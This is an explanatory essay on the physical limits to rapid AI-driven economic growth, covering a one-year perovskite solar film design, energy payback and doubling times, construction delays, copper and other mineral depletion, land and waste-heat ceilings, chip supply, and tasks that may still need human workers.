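Ordinary solar plants last about 25 years, and most of a panel's mass is there to make it durable. A fast-growing economy has little use for durability, so Binder, with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.7, designed a solar power system in which every part needs to last only one year.

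Most of the energy savings come from using less material, because there is limited room to reduce the energy used per kilogram. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal. The best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice that minimum, a ratio that decades of engineering have hardly changed.

The panel is a plastic film about as thick as a sheet of paper. Machines unroll it across the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well even in very thin layers. The two layers form a tandem cell, in which the upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures near-infrared light. A square meter weighs about 100 grams, compared with roughly 10 kilograms for an ordinary glass-covered panel.

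Making a square meter of this film takes 4.08 megajoules. At a sunny site, about 200 watts of sunlight fall on it on average, counting nights. If the film turns 25 percent of that into electricity and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, it delivers 40 watts. Its payback time is

4,080,000 joules / 40 watts = 102,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours.

Most users will be elsewhere and will also need power at night. Copper cables carry the current from each hectare of film to a converter, which raises the voltage for transmission. Aluminum lines on steel towers then carry the power across the country. Iron-air batteries store some of it for the night. They charge by turning iron ore into metallic iron and discharge by letting the iron react with oxygen from the air. They return only about 55 percent of the electricity they take in, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion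 batteries, but lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material to store the same amount of energy.

The table gives the payback time of the whole system, using the energy that industry now needs to make each material.

| Transmission distance | Without storage | With storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
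| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 days | 28.4 days |

Over short distances, batteries require more energy than they save. Over long distances, they reduce the total energy required because a line without storage has to carry the midday peak and stands idle all night. For the same average power and losses, such a line needs about 2.5 times as much conductor as one with storage. An owner can avoid most of the energy needed for transmission by putting the factories next to the solar fields.

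### Factories and delays

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a doubling time of about a week, but the 10.4-day figure leaves out the energy that goes into the smelters, workshops and trucks that build the system.

In an ordinary economy, the energy used to build a machine matters little, because a smelter, for example, makes metal for decades. In a fast-growing economy with growth rate r, the average machine is only 1/r old, so the energy used to build it is spread over much less output. Binder measures this with a breakeven time, the energy needed to build a machine divided by the rate at which energy passes through it. An aluminum smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build and makes metal that embodies 62 terajoules a year, so it breaks even after 16 days.

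If a step in production directly uses T days' worth of the solar system's output and its machinery has a breakeven time of b days, the full cost of that step is

T × (1 + rb).

Binder adds up 36 such steps for the system with storage and 1,000 kilometers of transmission. Its payback time becomes 10.4 + 154r days, with r now measured per day. At the fastest possible growth, the growth rate multiplied by the payback time equals 1:

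r × (10.4 + 154r) = 1.

The solution is r = 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year, and a doubling time of 13 days.

Delays lengthen the doubling time a little further. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, but those metals account for only about 4 percent of the energy. Most of the energy is used a day or two before the system starts, when the main delay is waiting for sunrise. The factories take two to three weeks to build, or up to five for the hottest ones, which have to warm up slowly to keep their linings from cracking. With these delays included, the system doubles in 16 days, still assuming that all the factories are in one place.

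Transport would add to that. Binder tested delays of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain, for systems with and without storage and long transmission lines. The doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

### How conservative the design is

All of these materials exist, and Binder's main calculation uses the energy it takes to make them today. But nobody has built the system, and some of its parts have worked only in a laboratory or for much less than a year.

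| Part | What exists | What the design assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Silicon panels that last 25 years; perovskite tandem cells with 28 percent efficiency in the laboratory | Mass-produced plastic film that keeps 25 percent efficiency through a year outdoors |
| Storage catalyst | Tests lasting hundreds of hours | A year of daily use, or 8,760 hours |
| Power lines | Aluminum lines on steel towers | Much the same, with parts that need to last only a year |
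| Factories | Present industrial plants | Mostly between equally heavy and six times lighter for the same output |
| Trucks | Fleets that stand idle for much of the day | Round-the-clock fleets that take 19 times less energy to build for the same work |

Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the lightest plant that could carry out each step and how long the plants would take to build. These estimates are design targets, not measurements. The build times of two to five weeks are especially ambitious, since the fastest builders of large factories now need about six months.

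Binder partly tests the factory estimates by replacing them with the amount of capital that American industry uses today. This raises the doubling time, before delays, from 13 days to 32. If the light factories turned out to be impossible, the system could still double in about a month. But the calculation still assumes that the new panel and storage designs work.

Using simpler storage catalysts would weaken the design only slightly, because the batteries would still return about 50 percent of the electricity instead of 55. The panel has no substitute that comes as close in performance. If it failed after three months, its owner would have to replace it four times a year, but the film accounts for only about a sixth of the energy that goes into the 1,000-kilometer system with storage. It would be a bigger problem if nobody could make the film cheaply in large sheets, because the design would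 then have to return to much heavier panels.

Even a large error in the payback time would still allow fast growth. If the 1,000-kilometer system with storage took ten times as much energy to build as Binder estimates, its payback time would be about 104 days. An economy growing at 1.15 per year and replacing all its power equipment annually would then use about half its electricity to build that equipment. An economy using present solar panels couldn't grow that fast.

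If such an economy can spend half its electricity on building more power equipment, doubling in a year requires an energy payback time below 0.72 years, or about nine months. That is a little over a quarter shorter than the one year in life-cycle studies, and less than half of Binder's 1.6 years. Lighter silicon panels might be enough, without perovskites or AI-designed factories. The two-week doubling time is speculative, but the conclusion that solar energy need not prevent annual doubling depends on much smaller improvements.

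The two-week limit would apply only to energy production. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, could well keep the economy growing more slowly than that.

### How fast solar power has actually grown

Installers worldwide added 242 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2022 and 465 in 2023, according to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), a report from the International Energy Agency's solar power program. According to the report, annual installations grew 93 percent in 2023, 28 percent in 2024 and 16 percent in 2025, when they reached 698 gigawatts.

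Other counts for 2025 are lower, including the 605 gigawatts in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The 698 gigawatts include about 90 that experts added to the reported figures, partly because some countries report a plant's output to the grid instead of the larger capacity of its panels.

The payback limit applies to the growth of total operating solar capacity, which has been slower than the growth of annual installations. Total capacity doubled from one terawatt to two in the two years to November 2024, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025*. It has grown more slowly since.

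| Measure | Growth rate r (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Annual installations, 2022 to 2023 | 0.66 | 1.1 years |
| Total capacity, late 2022 to late 2024 | 0.35 | 2 years |
| Total capacity, 2025 | 0.27 | 2.6 years |
| Total capacity, 2026 (forecast) | 0.17 | 4.1 years |
| Limit from a 1.6-year payback time | 0.64 | 1.1 years |

The International Energy Agency estimates that 547 gigawatts of new solar capacity will be added in 2026. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that this would be the first annual decline in more than a decade. The research firm BloombergNEF expects a similar 556 gigawatts and attributes the decline mainly to China, where it predicts a fall of 37 percent. New Chinese rules make solar producers sell their electricity on the open market, at much lower prices than before.

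Both organizations expect growth to resume in 2027, but slowly. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the agency expects 3.6 terawatts of additions from 2026 to 2031. At that rate, total capacity would take a little over five years to double from its level at the end of 2025.

Energy supply doesn't explain the slowdown, because solar plants could have supplied all the energy for their own expansion. They generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to pv magazine. The capacity added that year would generate about 750 terawatt-hours annually at the same output per gigawatt. With an energy payback time of 1 to 1.6 years, building it took roughly 750 to 1,200 terawatt-hours, or 27 to 43 percent of what solar plants generated.

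A shortage of factories doesn't explain it either. IEA PVPS estimates that annual installations would have to reach about 1,000 gigawatts to use existing factories fully. Panel prices in China have fallen by more than 60 percent since early 2023, and manufacturers' losses since early 2024 have approached $5 billion. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found in *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026) that investment in solar power fell by 11.5 percent in 2025 even as installations rose by more than 15 percent. In a growing number of countries, the obstacles are permits, grid connections and a surplus of electricity at midday.

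An automated economy would use that electricity, and a determined government could issue the permits, so recent growth is weak evidence of a physical maximum. It is better evidence of how fast an energy industry can grow when the rest of the economy supplies its workers, steel and machines. The fastest growth in total capacity in recent years was one doubling in two years.

Existing solar panel factories would also be far too small. At full production, they could add about 1,070 terawatt-hours of annual generation each year, or about 3 percent of the world's electricity. Doubling the world's electricity in four years with solar power alone would take about eight times as many panels as they can make, and replacing the oil and gas that industry burns directly would take still more.

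## How many doublings minerals, land and heat allow

Land, ore and heat mostly limit how large industry can become, while energy payback time limits how fast it can grow. Even a very high limit on size allows few doublings. An economy that can grow by a factor of M can double log₂ M times, which is about 6.6 times if M is 100 and about ten times if M is 1,000. Each tenfold increase in M adds only about 3.3 doublings.

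The same arithmetic applies to fuel. According to Palladium's *The Limits to Growth Are Interplanetary*, exponential growth would eventually exhaust fossil fuels even if new technology multiplied the accessible reserves by a thousand or a million. If consumption doubled every year, a thousandfold increase in reserves would delay exhaustion by about 10 years, and a millionfold increase by about 20.

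Deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in seawater, is a more extreme example. Fusion reactors could in principle run on it, and Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that the oceans contain enough to supply today's energy use for 25 billion years. If energy use doubled every year, the same deuterium would last 34 years.

Ore affects how fast the economy can grow as well as how large it can get. Miners use the best deposits first, so as the economy grows, they need more equipment to produce each tonne of metal.

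### Copper and falling ore grades

An ore's grade is the share of it that is metal. Copper mines now average about 0.5 percent, so miners dig and crush 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. At half that grade, they would process 400 tonnes. The cost of smelting stays the same, because mills first turn any copper ore into a concentrate of about 30 percent copper.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that the equipment a mine needs per tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's grade. He cites a study of 34 metals in which energy use across the whole supply chain rose more slowly than that as grade fell, and another study in which the costs of mining and milling alone rose faster, because poorer ore needs finer grinding.

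People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling the economy with present methods would therefore take roughly another 800 million tonnes. The table gives Binder's estimates for larger economies, with total copper scaled up in proportion.

| Size of economy | Total copper mined | Grade of newest mines | Rock per tonne of copper | Mining equipment per tonne |
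|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.6 billion tonnes | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 4 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 8 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times |

The last row is doubtful. It requires 7.2 billion more tonnes of copper, but geologists estimate that 5 to 6 billion remain, including undiscovered deposits. That supply is enough for about three doublings at today's rate of use. The grade of 0.15 percent is also below the practical minimum of about 0.2 percent for ordinary mills. Binder accepts that his extrapolation probably no longer holds here.

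Copper becomes much harder to extract below a grade of about 0.1 percent. Above that grade, it forms separate mineral grains, which a mill can float away from the crushed rock. Below it, individual copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common rock, and a plant has to break down the whole rock chemically to free them. The geologist Brian Skinner described this barrier in 1976. Crossing it would multiply the energy needed by an estimated 100 to 1,000.

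The barrier weakens one argument that copper won't limit growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) calculates that supplying 100 times today's energy with ordinary solar plants would take 20 billion tonnes of copper, about three times the known and estimated supply, but notes that the continental crust contains 132 trillion tonnes. However, the average grade of the crust is 0.006 percent, far below the barrier. The paper's other suggestion, that better technology could use less copper or replace it, is more promising.

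Copper's main use is to carry electricity, which aluminum can also do. An aluminum cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Motors and transformers wound with aluminum are about 1.3 times as large. Aluminum makes up about 8 percent of the crust and has no barrier like copper's, but smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so the half tonne needed to replace a tonne of copper cable would take about 7.5. A copper shortage would mostly make equipment bulkier and increase energy demand.

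### Iron, nickel and byproduct metals

The next table shows how much more mining equipment each tonne of metal would require, compared with today, if the economy grew without changing its methods.

| Metal | 2 times today's economy | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminum | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
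| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Iron matters most because steel makes up much of a fast-growing economy. The best iron ores contain about 65 percent iron and the worst about 30, so the worst require only about twice as much rock per tonne of iron.

Nickel has few rich deposits. The richest tenth of its resources holds only 1.7 percent of the metal, compared with 15 to 20 percent for iron and zinc. Metal-rich rocks on the Pacific seabed contain another 270 million tonnes of nickel, about 70 years of present production. As of 2025, no company had mined them commercially, and regulators hadn't finished the mining rules.

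Supplies of cobalt and dysprosium are harder to expand because both are byproducts. Nearly all cobalt comes from copper and nickel mines, so its supply depends on how much of those metals is mined. Battery makers can avoid cobalt, and many already do. Dysprosium, which helps the magnets in electric motors withstand heat, occurs in fixed proportions with other rare earth elements. An automated economy might have to mine and process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths, but they store only about a tenth as much energy as rare earth magnets.

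These shortages could affect one country well before they affected the world. Indonesia mines about 60 percent of the world's nickel, and most dysprosium comes from southern China and Myanmar.

### How much depletion slows growth

Metals have little effect on the growth rate in Binder's model. The economy grows at 0.79 per year when the model includes emergency operating hours and the cost of replacing workers. Metal ore depletion over the first several doublings lowers this by about 0.02, which lengthens the doubling time by about eight days. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, the rate would fall only to 0.75.

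The effect is small because mining makes up only about 4 percent of the supply chain for new capital. But these results apply only while costs rise gradually, so they don't cover an economy that has to extract copper from common rock.

Oil and gas matter far more. If producing them took 20 times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall to 0.23. Oil would also probably run out before the economy had doubled twice. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels, of which Binder attributes 500 billion to building today's capital. Two doublings would add three times that capital, and building it would take 1,500 billion barrels, about all that remains. Trucks, ships and chemical plants would also use oil during the expansion.

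Industry could make liquid fuel from coal or gas, or switch to electricity with some loss of speed. In the long run, it would have to stop depending on fuels from the ground. Lemoine (2025), in *Energy and Growth*, concludes from an economic model that only a manufactured energy source, such as solar panels, can sustain growth.

### How quickly mines can respond

In the model, mining is more expensive, but mines can expand as fast as the rest of the economy. This may be too optimistic. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, so adding 800 million tonnes in one year would take about 35 times that. An automated economy wouldn't have to copy the wiring in every house, but it would still need far more mines before it could double annually. World copper output grew about twentyfold in the century to 2013, or a little over four doublings.

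Falling ore grades make expansion harder. A survey cited by Binder found that average grades at Chilean copper mines fell by 25 percent between 2003 and 2013, while the mines' energy use rose by 46 percent. Mills also need a lot of water, and many of Chile's mines are in a desert. A new mine takes years of exploration and construction before it produces any ore. If this took five years, an economy that doubled annually would have to start building mines for an economy 32 times its present size.

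Financing can also slow supply. The economists Vespignani and Smyth (2025) argue that investors demand higher returns from critical-mineral projects with unsolved technical or other problems, such as many lithium and cobalt mines. This discourages investment and could reduce what AI adds to mining productivity. A government in an industrial race would still have to find the ore, even if it funded the projects and waived the permits.

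The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon expects environmental and resource limits to end global economic growth within this century. When China stopped exporting rare earths, most commentators expected new mines elsewhere to relieve the shortage. He objects that miners would have to turn to poorer deposits, which take more energy to mine and cause more pollution.

Predictions that resources will run out have a poor record. In *Limits to Growth*, Goff (2025) notes that the 1972 report of the same name made three projections of how long resources would last, one of which assumed five times the known reserves. All three projected that oil and natural gas would run out by 2024. Forethought argues that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used less, found substitutes or got better at mining.

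This history is good evidence that industry can adapt to scarce materials, but weaker evidence that it can do so quickly. Past adjustments took decades, while demand grew by a few percent a year. AI engineers might find substitutes much sooner, but they would have much less time. Minerals seem more likely to slow the early doublings than to stop growth.

### Land for solar power

The plastic solar film that Binder designed delivers an average of 40 watts per square meter at a sunny site. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometers of land, so covering all of it would yield

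149 × 10¹² m² × 40 W/m² ≈ 6,000 terawatts.

The world now uses about 18 terawatts, or 20 by Nachtrieb and Smith's count. Growth from 18 to 6,000 terawatts is a factor of about 330, or 8.4 doublings. This ceiling is generous because it treats every place as sunny and leaves no room for farms, forests or cities. Using a tenth of the land would allow about five doublings. Covering all the oceans as well as the land would add fewer than two doublings to the 8.4.

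MacAskill is more optimistic and writes that less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times today's energy. But he assumes panels could use all 500 watts of sunlight per square meter. If panels supplied 40 watts per square meter, producing the same energy would take about an eighth of the oceans or 30 percent of all land. One unit of electricity can often replace two or three units of fuel energy, which would reduce the area needed, but not to 2 percent.

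One large country would still have plenty of room. China and the United States each have roughly nine million square kilometers of land. Film on a tenth of either country would yield 36 terawatts, twice what the world uses now.

Some of the film's ingredients would run short before the land did. Binder estimates that the design would use up known reserves of iodine and cesium at around 100 terawatts, after two and a half doublings. Seawater contains far more iodine, and he thinks engineers could design a version without cesium.

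### Heat and climate

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts of heating from the greenhouse gases people have added. For small amounts of waste heat, they use the approximation

warming = T × Q / ((1 − A) × S).

T is the Earth's average temperature, about 288 kelvin, and Q is the waste heat in watts per square meter. A is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects, about 0.3, and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts per square meter. Each additional watt of waste heat per square meter therefore warms the planet by about 0.3 °C.

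After six doublings of energy use, waste heat would be about as strong as today's added greenhouse heating and would raise temperatures by 0.8 °C. The warming would be 3 °C after eight doublings and 12 °C after ten. Mullan and Haqq-Misra reach similar figures in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018), with 7 °C of warming at 12,000 terawatts and 12 °C at 22,000.

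These calculations hold the atmosphere fixed, but warmer air would hold more water vapor and trap more heat, so the eventual warming would probably be greater. The oceans would delay much of that warming for decades, so a fast-growing economy could pass a safe level well before anyone felt the full effect.

Fossil fuels and nuclear power release heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels add heat only by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected, but the amount can still be large. Suppose the film reflects 10 percent of sunlight and delivers 20 percent as electricity. It then adds as much heat as the electricity it supplies on a desert that reflects 30 percent, and a quarter as much on darker ground that reflects 15 percent. Covering all land with the film would therefore warm the planet by 0.9 to 3.5 °C.

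Carbon dioxide is a bigger problem than waste heat for an economy that runs on fossil fuels. If emissions doubled annually, six doublings would cause roughly another 1.5 °C of warming. An economy that doubled more slowly would emit even more by the time it reached the same size. Coal wouldn't run out in time to prevent this, since by Nachtrieb and Smith's resource figures there is enough for about nine annual doublings of the world's entire energy use.

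| Ceiling | Growth from today | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, if used only for construction | 4 times | 2 |
| Copper, at today's rate of use | 8 times | 3 |
| Solar film on a tenth of all land | 33 times | 5 |
| Waste heat equal to today's added greenhouse heating | 67 times | 6 |
| Solar film on all land | 330 times | 8.4 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,600 times | 13 |
| The Sun's total output | 19 trillion times | 44 |

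Oil and copper would run short first, but both have substitutes. The next limit depends on the energy source. Carbon dioxide would constrain a coal-powered economy first, waste heat a nuclear one, and competition for land a solar one. All three would become serious after roughly five to eight doublings, though none would stop growth as abruptly as running out of oil.

Forethought also expects energy to set the limit, but it thinks energy use could reach 1,000 to 10,000 times today's level. The lower figure is three times what the film could supply if it covered all land, and the higher one exceeds all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

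### Industry beyond the Earth

Moving industry into space would remove most of these limits. Solar collectors there would take up no land, and their waste heat would not warm the Earth. MacAskill estimates that capturing 0.1 percent of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would supply more than a billion times today's energy use, or about 30 doublings.

But an industry in space would have to start small, while industry on Earth was already large. Even in its designers' optimum case, the lunar factory needed 18 years to match the Earth's industrial output at the time. Industry on Earth could complete its available doublings sooner. In Binder's transition model, the first two doublings of energy output take about seven years. Six more, at 1.2 years each, would bring the total to about 14 years.

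The contest on Earth would probably be decided by then. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the idea that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. If so, a country would need to gain only one doubling on its rival. Even if dominance required ten times the rival's production, it would need to gain only 3.3 doublings.

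Space would matter sooner if two rivals grew at the same rate and reached the Earth's limits together. Neither could then outgrow the other on Earth, and the first to build a self-replicating factory in space could start growing again while the other stayed the same size.

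## Construction delays, chip supply and work that stays human

The Earth has room for several more doublings of industry, but an owner still faces obstacles to building the factories. Materials sit unused while plants are under construction, the most advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, some jobs may still need people, and governments may refuse permission.

Some of these obstacles slow exponential growth without ending it. If every factory takes an extra year to build, output still doubles, but less often. A fixed yearly supply of a necessary input, such as imported parts, is worse because it eventually makes growth linear.

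### How delays slow growth

A construction lag is the delay between committing materials to new equipment or buildings and getting output from them. Suppose an economy's capital can produce k times its own value in new capital each year, and all new capital starts work L years after it is made. The machines that start work today then date from L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−rL). The growth rate r therefore has to satisfy

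r = k × e^(−rL).

With no delay, r equals k. With k = 1 and a delay of six months, r is 0.70, because e^(−0.70 × 0.5) is also 0.70. The table also includes a two-year delay and an economy whose capital is twice as productive.

| Delay | Growth rate if k = 1 | Doubling time if k = 1 | Growth rate if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 8 months | 2.00 |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.13 |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 20 months | 0.60 |

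A two-year construction delay adds only about 11 months to the doubling time, because factories begun earlier keep opening in the meantime. But long delays remove much of the benefit of better machines. Doubling k doubles the growth rate when there is no delay, but raises it by 41 percent when the delay is two years.

The average delay is shorter than the construction time because materials arrive gradually. A factory's foundations sit unused until it opens, while the last machines to arrive are used almost immediately, so Binder takes the average delay to be half the construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which makes the average delay just under three months. Most factories take one to two years, for an average delay of six months to a year. Standard machinery takes weeks to deliver, and some specialized equipment takes more than a year.

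For the whole American economy at emergency operating hours, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.79 per year before accounting for delays and depletion. Adding an average delay of six months for structures and about five weeks for equipment lowers the rate to 0.63, while using separate delays for each industry gives 0.68. These delays raise the doubling time from about ten and a half months to 12 or 13 months.

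Structures and equipment have roughly equal weight in this economy, so the same reasoning gives a rough range. Building every structure at Tesla's speed would allow a growth rate of about 0.70, which doubles the economy in 12 months. Taking two years over each one would allow about 0.56, which doubles it in 15.

These figures cover production time and exclude the time customers spend waiting for their orders to be started. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but a buyer may wait years because the manufacturers have so many other orders. This queue would disappear once an economy had enough transformer plants, but delays in the first few years of expansion could be much longer than the model assumes. Some steps are also hard to speed up. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and an advanced chip spends about 90 days in production.

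In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) model varying delays, with some investment taking effect at once and some much later. For k = 1 and an average delay of two years, their equations give a growth rate of 0.50, slightly higher than the 0.43 for a fixed two-year delay. They conclude that delays would prevent explosive growth only if investment responded much more slowly than the economy grew.

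But they count growth above 30 percent a year as explosive, and at 30 percent an economy doubles in 2.6 years. They cite China as a precedent, which sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached about 15. An economy that doubled every year would grow by 100 percent a year, far faster than China ever did.

### Whether chip production can double every year

The AI models that control the robots run on advanced chips, and some critics of the one-year doubling time think chips would be the main bottleneck. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with very short-wavelength light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, supplies them. The critics doubt that the number of machines could double within a year at any price, because ASML would first need more factory space, more trained staff and more output from its suppliers.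 New chip plants also take time to reach full output after they open.

Binder replies that chips make up too small a share of the economy's capital to hold it back, even if they became much more expensive. The industry could also offset long construction times by starting more plants in advance. If a chip plant takes three years to build and demand doubles annually, builders have to start enough plants now to meet eight times today's demand.

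This works once growth is under way, but nobody will have started those plants three years before the boom begins. For the first three years, chips can come only from plants that already exist or are under construction. Chips' small share of total cost doesn't help, because a robot is useless without one.

Binder's calculations can't settle the question. His test of tenfold costs makes chips more expensive but never unavailable. He also acknowledges that his transition model, which has only 71 industries, could hide a chip shortage inside a broader industry.

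Older kinds of chips could ease the shortage. Manufacturers can make them without extreme ultraviolet machines, so their production should be easier to expand. They are good enough for controlling motors, reading sensors and converting power. They could also run AI models, though this would take more chips and more electricity. The shortage would then raise costs instead of setting a fixed limit, and in Binder's test, added costs slow growth but don't stop it.

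The chip shortage may also come late. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, assuming matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second. In Binder's transition model, robots replace about 80 million workers by roughly the fourth year, so even the hardware of 2023 might have been enough to control them if it were used for nothing else. By the eighth year, the robots would be doing the work of roughly a billion people or more.

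Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that raw AI computing capacity in the United States more than tripled in both 2024 and 2025. But part of that growth came from better chips rather than more factories, and chipmakers can also switch existing production from other products to AI chips.

AI can't keep growing for long by taking memory chips from other uses. If AI already used half of the memory chips manufacturers could make, switching the other half to AI would allow only one more doubling, and further growth would require new plants.

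Those plants would compete with other projects for materials. Construction Dive reported that American construction input prices rose at an annualized rate of 12.6 percent in the first two months of 2026.

Chips therefore look more likely to slow the first few years of growth than to stop it permanently. The evidence is thin, since nobody has modeled chipmaking separately at these growth rates.

### Tasks that still need people

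Many economists expect AI to raise growth only modestly, because they doubt that machines will soon do every task. They point out that the steps in a production process depend on one another, so a failure in one can ruin the result however well the others go. In 1986, for example, rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Michael Kremer named a theory of economic development after the seals, and Charles Jones of Stanford University calls such essential tasks "weak links".

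Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe how easily one task can make up for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is zero, production needs every task in fixed proportions, just as a car needs four wheels and can't use a second engine instead. They set σ at 0.3. At any value below 1, even infinite output from some tasks leaves total output finite. If machines did a set of tasks for free and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

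(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is the share of total cost that those tasks account for now. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so making it free would add about 1 percent. Making all cognitive work free, about a third of output, would add 19 percent.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of a journal article by Jones, gives the same 19 percent. It also cites his observation that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

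The 19 percent figure is based on the assumption that "nothing else changed", so people who used to do cognitive work don't take other jobs. Suppose 100 workers are split evenly across 20 tasks, every product needs all 20, and machines take over 19 of them. If only the original five people do the last task, output can't rise, but if all 100 workers move to it, output can rise twentyfold before labor limits it again. Binder's answer to the weak-link objection is that workers can move in this way.

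The table shows how much output could rise if one task in 20 still needed people and machines could do unlimited amounts of the rest.

| Elasticity σ | Nobody changes tasks | All workers move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

The gains can exceed twentyfold when σ is above zero, because plentiful output from the other 19 tasks then partly makes up for the scarce one. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that workers move, which is one reason their numbers are much larger than Jones and Tonetti's.

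Twentyfold growth is 4.3 doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit in just over four years. Binder expects machines to be able to do the remaining tasks by then. If they can't, output can grow only as fast as the number of workers or their productivity, which Jones and Tonetti assume rises by 0.5 percent a year. The limit would come after 2.3 doublings if one task in five needed people, and after 6.6 if one in a hundred did.

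### When workers can't move

In the example of 100 workers, suppose only a tenth of the 95 displaced workers can do the remaining task. The number of workers doing it then rises from 5 to 14.5, so output rises 2.9-fold instead of twentyfold.

Workers may lack the skills. If the last task left to people is wiring high-voltage equipment, former accountants would need training, although AI systems could guide them through much of the work. Workers may also be unwilling to move to where the jobs are, such as a mine in the Arctic. Laws can be an even tighter limit. If a licensed inspector must sign off on every new plant, and the licensing board admits 500 people a year, having more people looking for work doesn't help.

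The limit also depends on the mix of industries. Construction's share of output would roughly quadruple in Binder's fastest-growing economy. If the remaining human task were in construction, each unit of total output would need about four times as much human work, and the limit would fall from twentyfold to fivefold.

People might also keep some tasks because they don't trust the machines. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which AI systems are so hard to control that a quarter of all tasks still need people. If σ is one third and workers can move to those tasks, output could still rise eightfold. But they think the need for people could prevent explosive growth, since that gain might take decades.

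### Whether industry needs the remaining tasks

Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably do for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. A machine economy could expand without most of this work, an objection Bayesian Investor raises in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones. Binder makes a similar objection about doctors, lawyers and babysitters. Erdil and Besiroglu add that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if human services held back GDP.

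This reply is strong when the question is about industrial power rather than average income. It doesn't address weak links inside the factories, such as the wiring and testing that people still do on robot assembly lines.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. They asked an AI research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They put the automated share of American private business at 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation continues at its historical pace, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

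They call their way of measuring automation "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation happened at half the pace they measured, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Once machines can do every task, production in Jones and Tonetti's model depends only on capital, as it does in Binder's. Jones and Tonetti therefore disagree with Binder mainly about when people stop being essential. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after the "vast majority" of weak links are automated. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. That forecast extends the rapid progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones, but robots in factories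 have not yet progressed as quickly.

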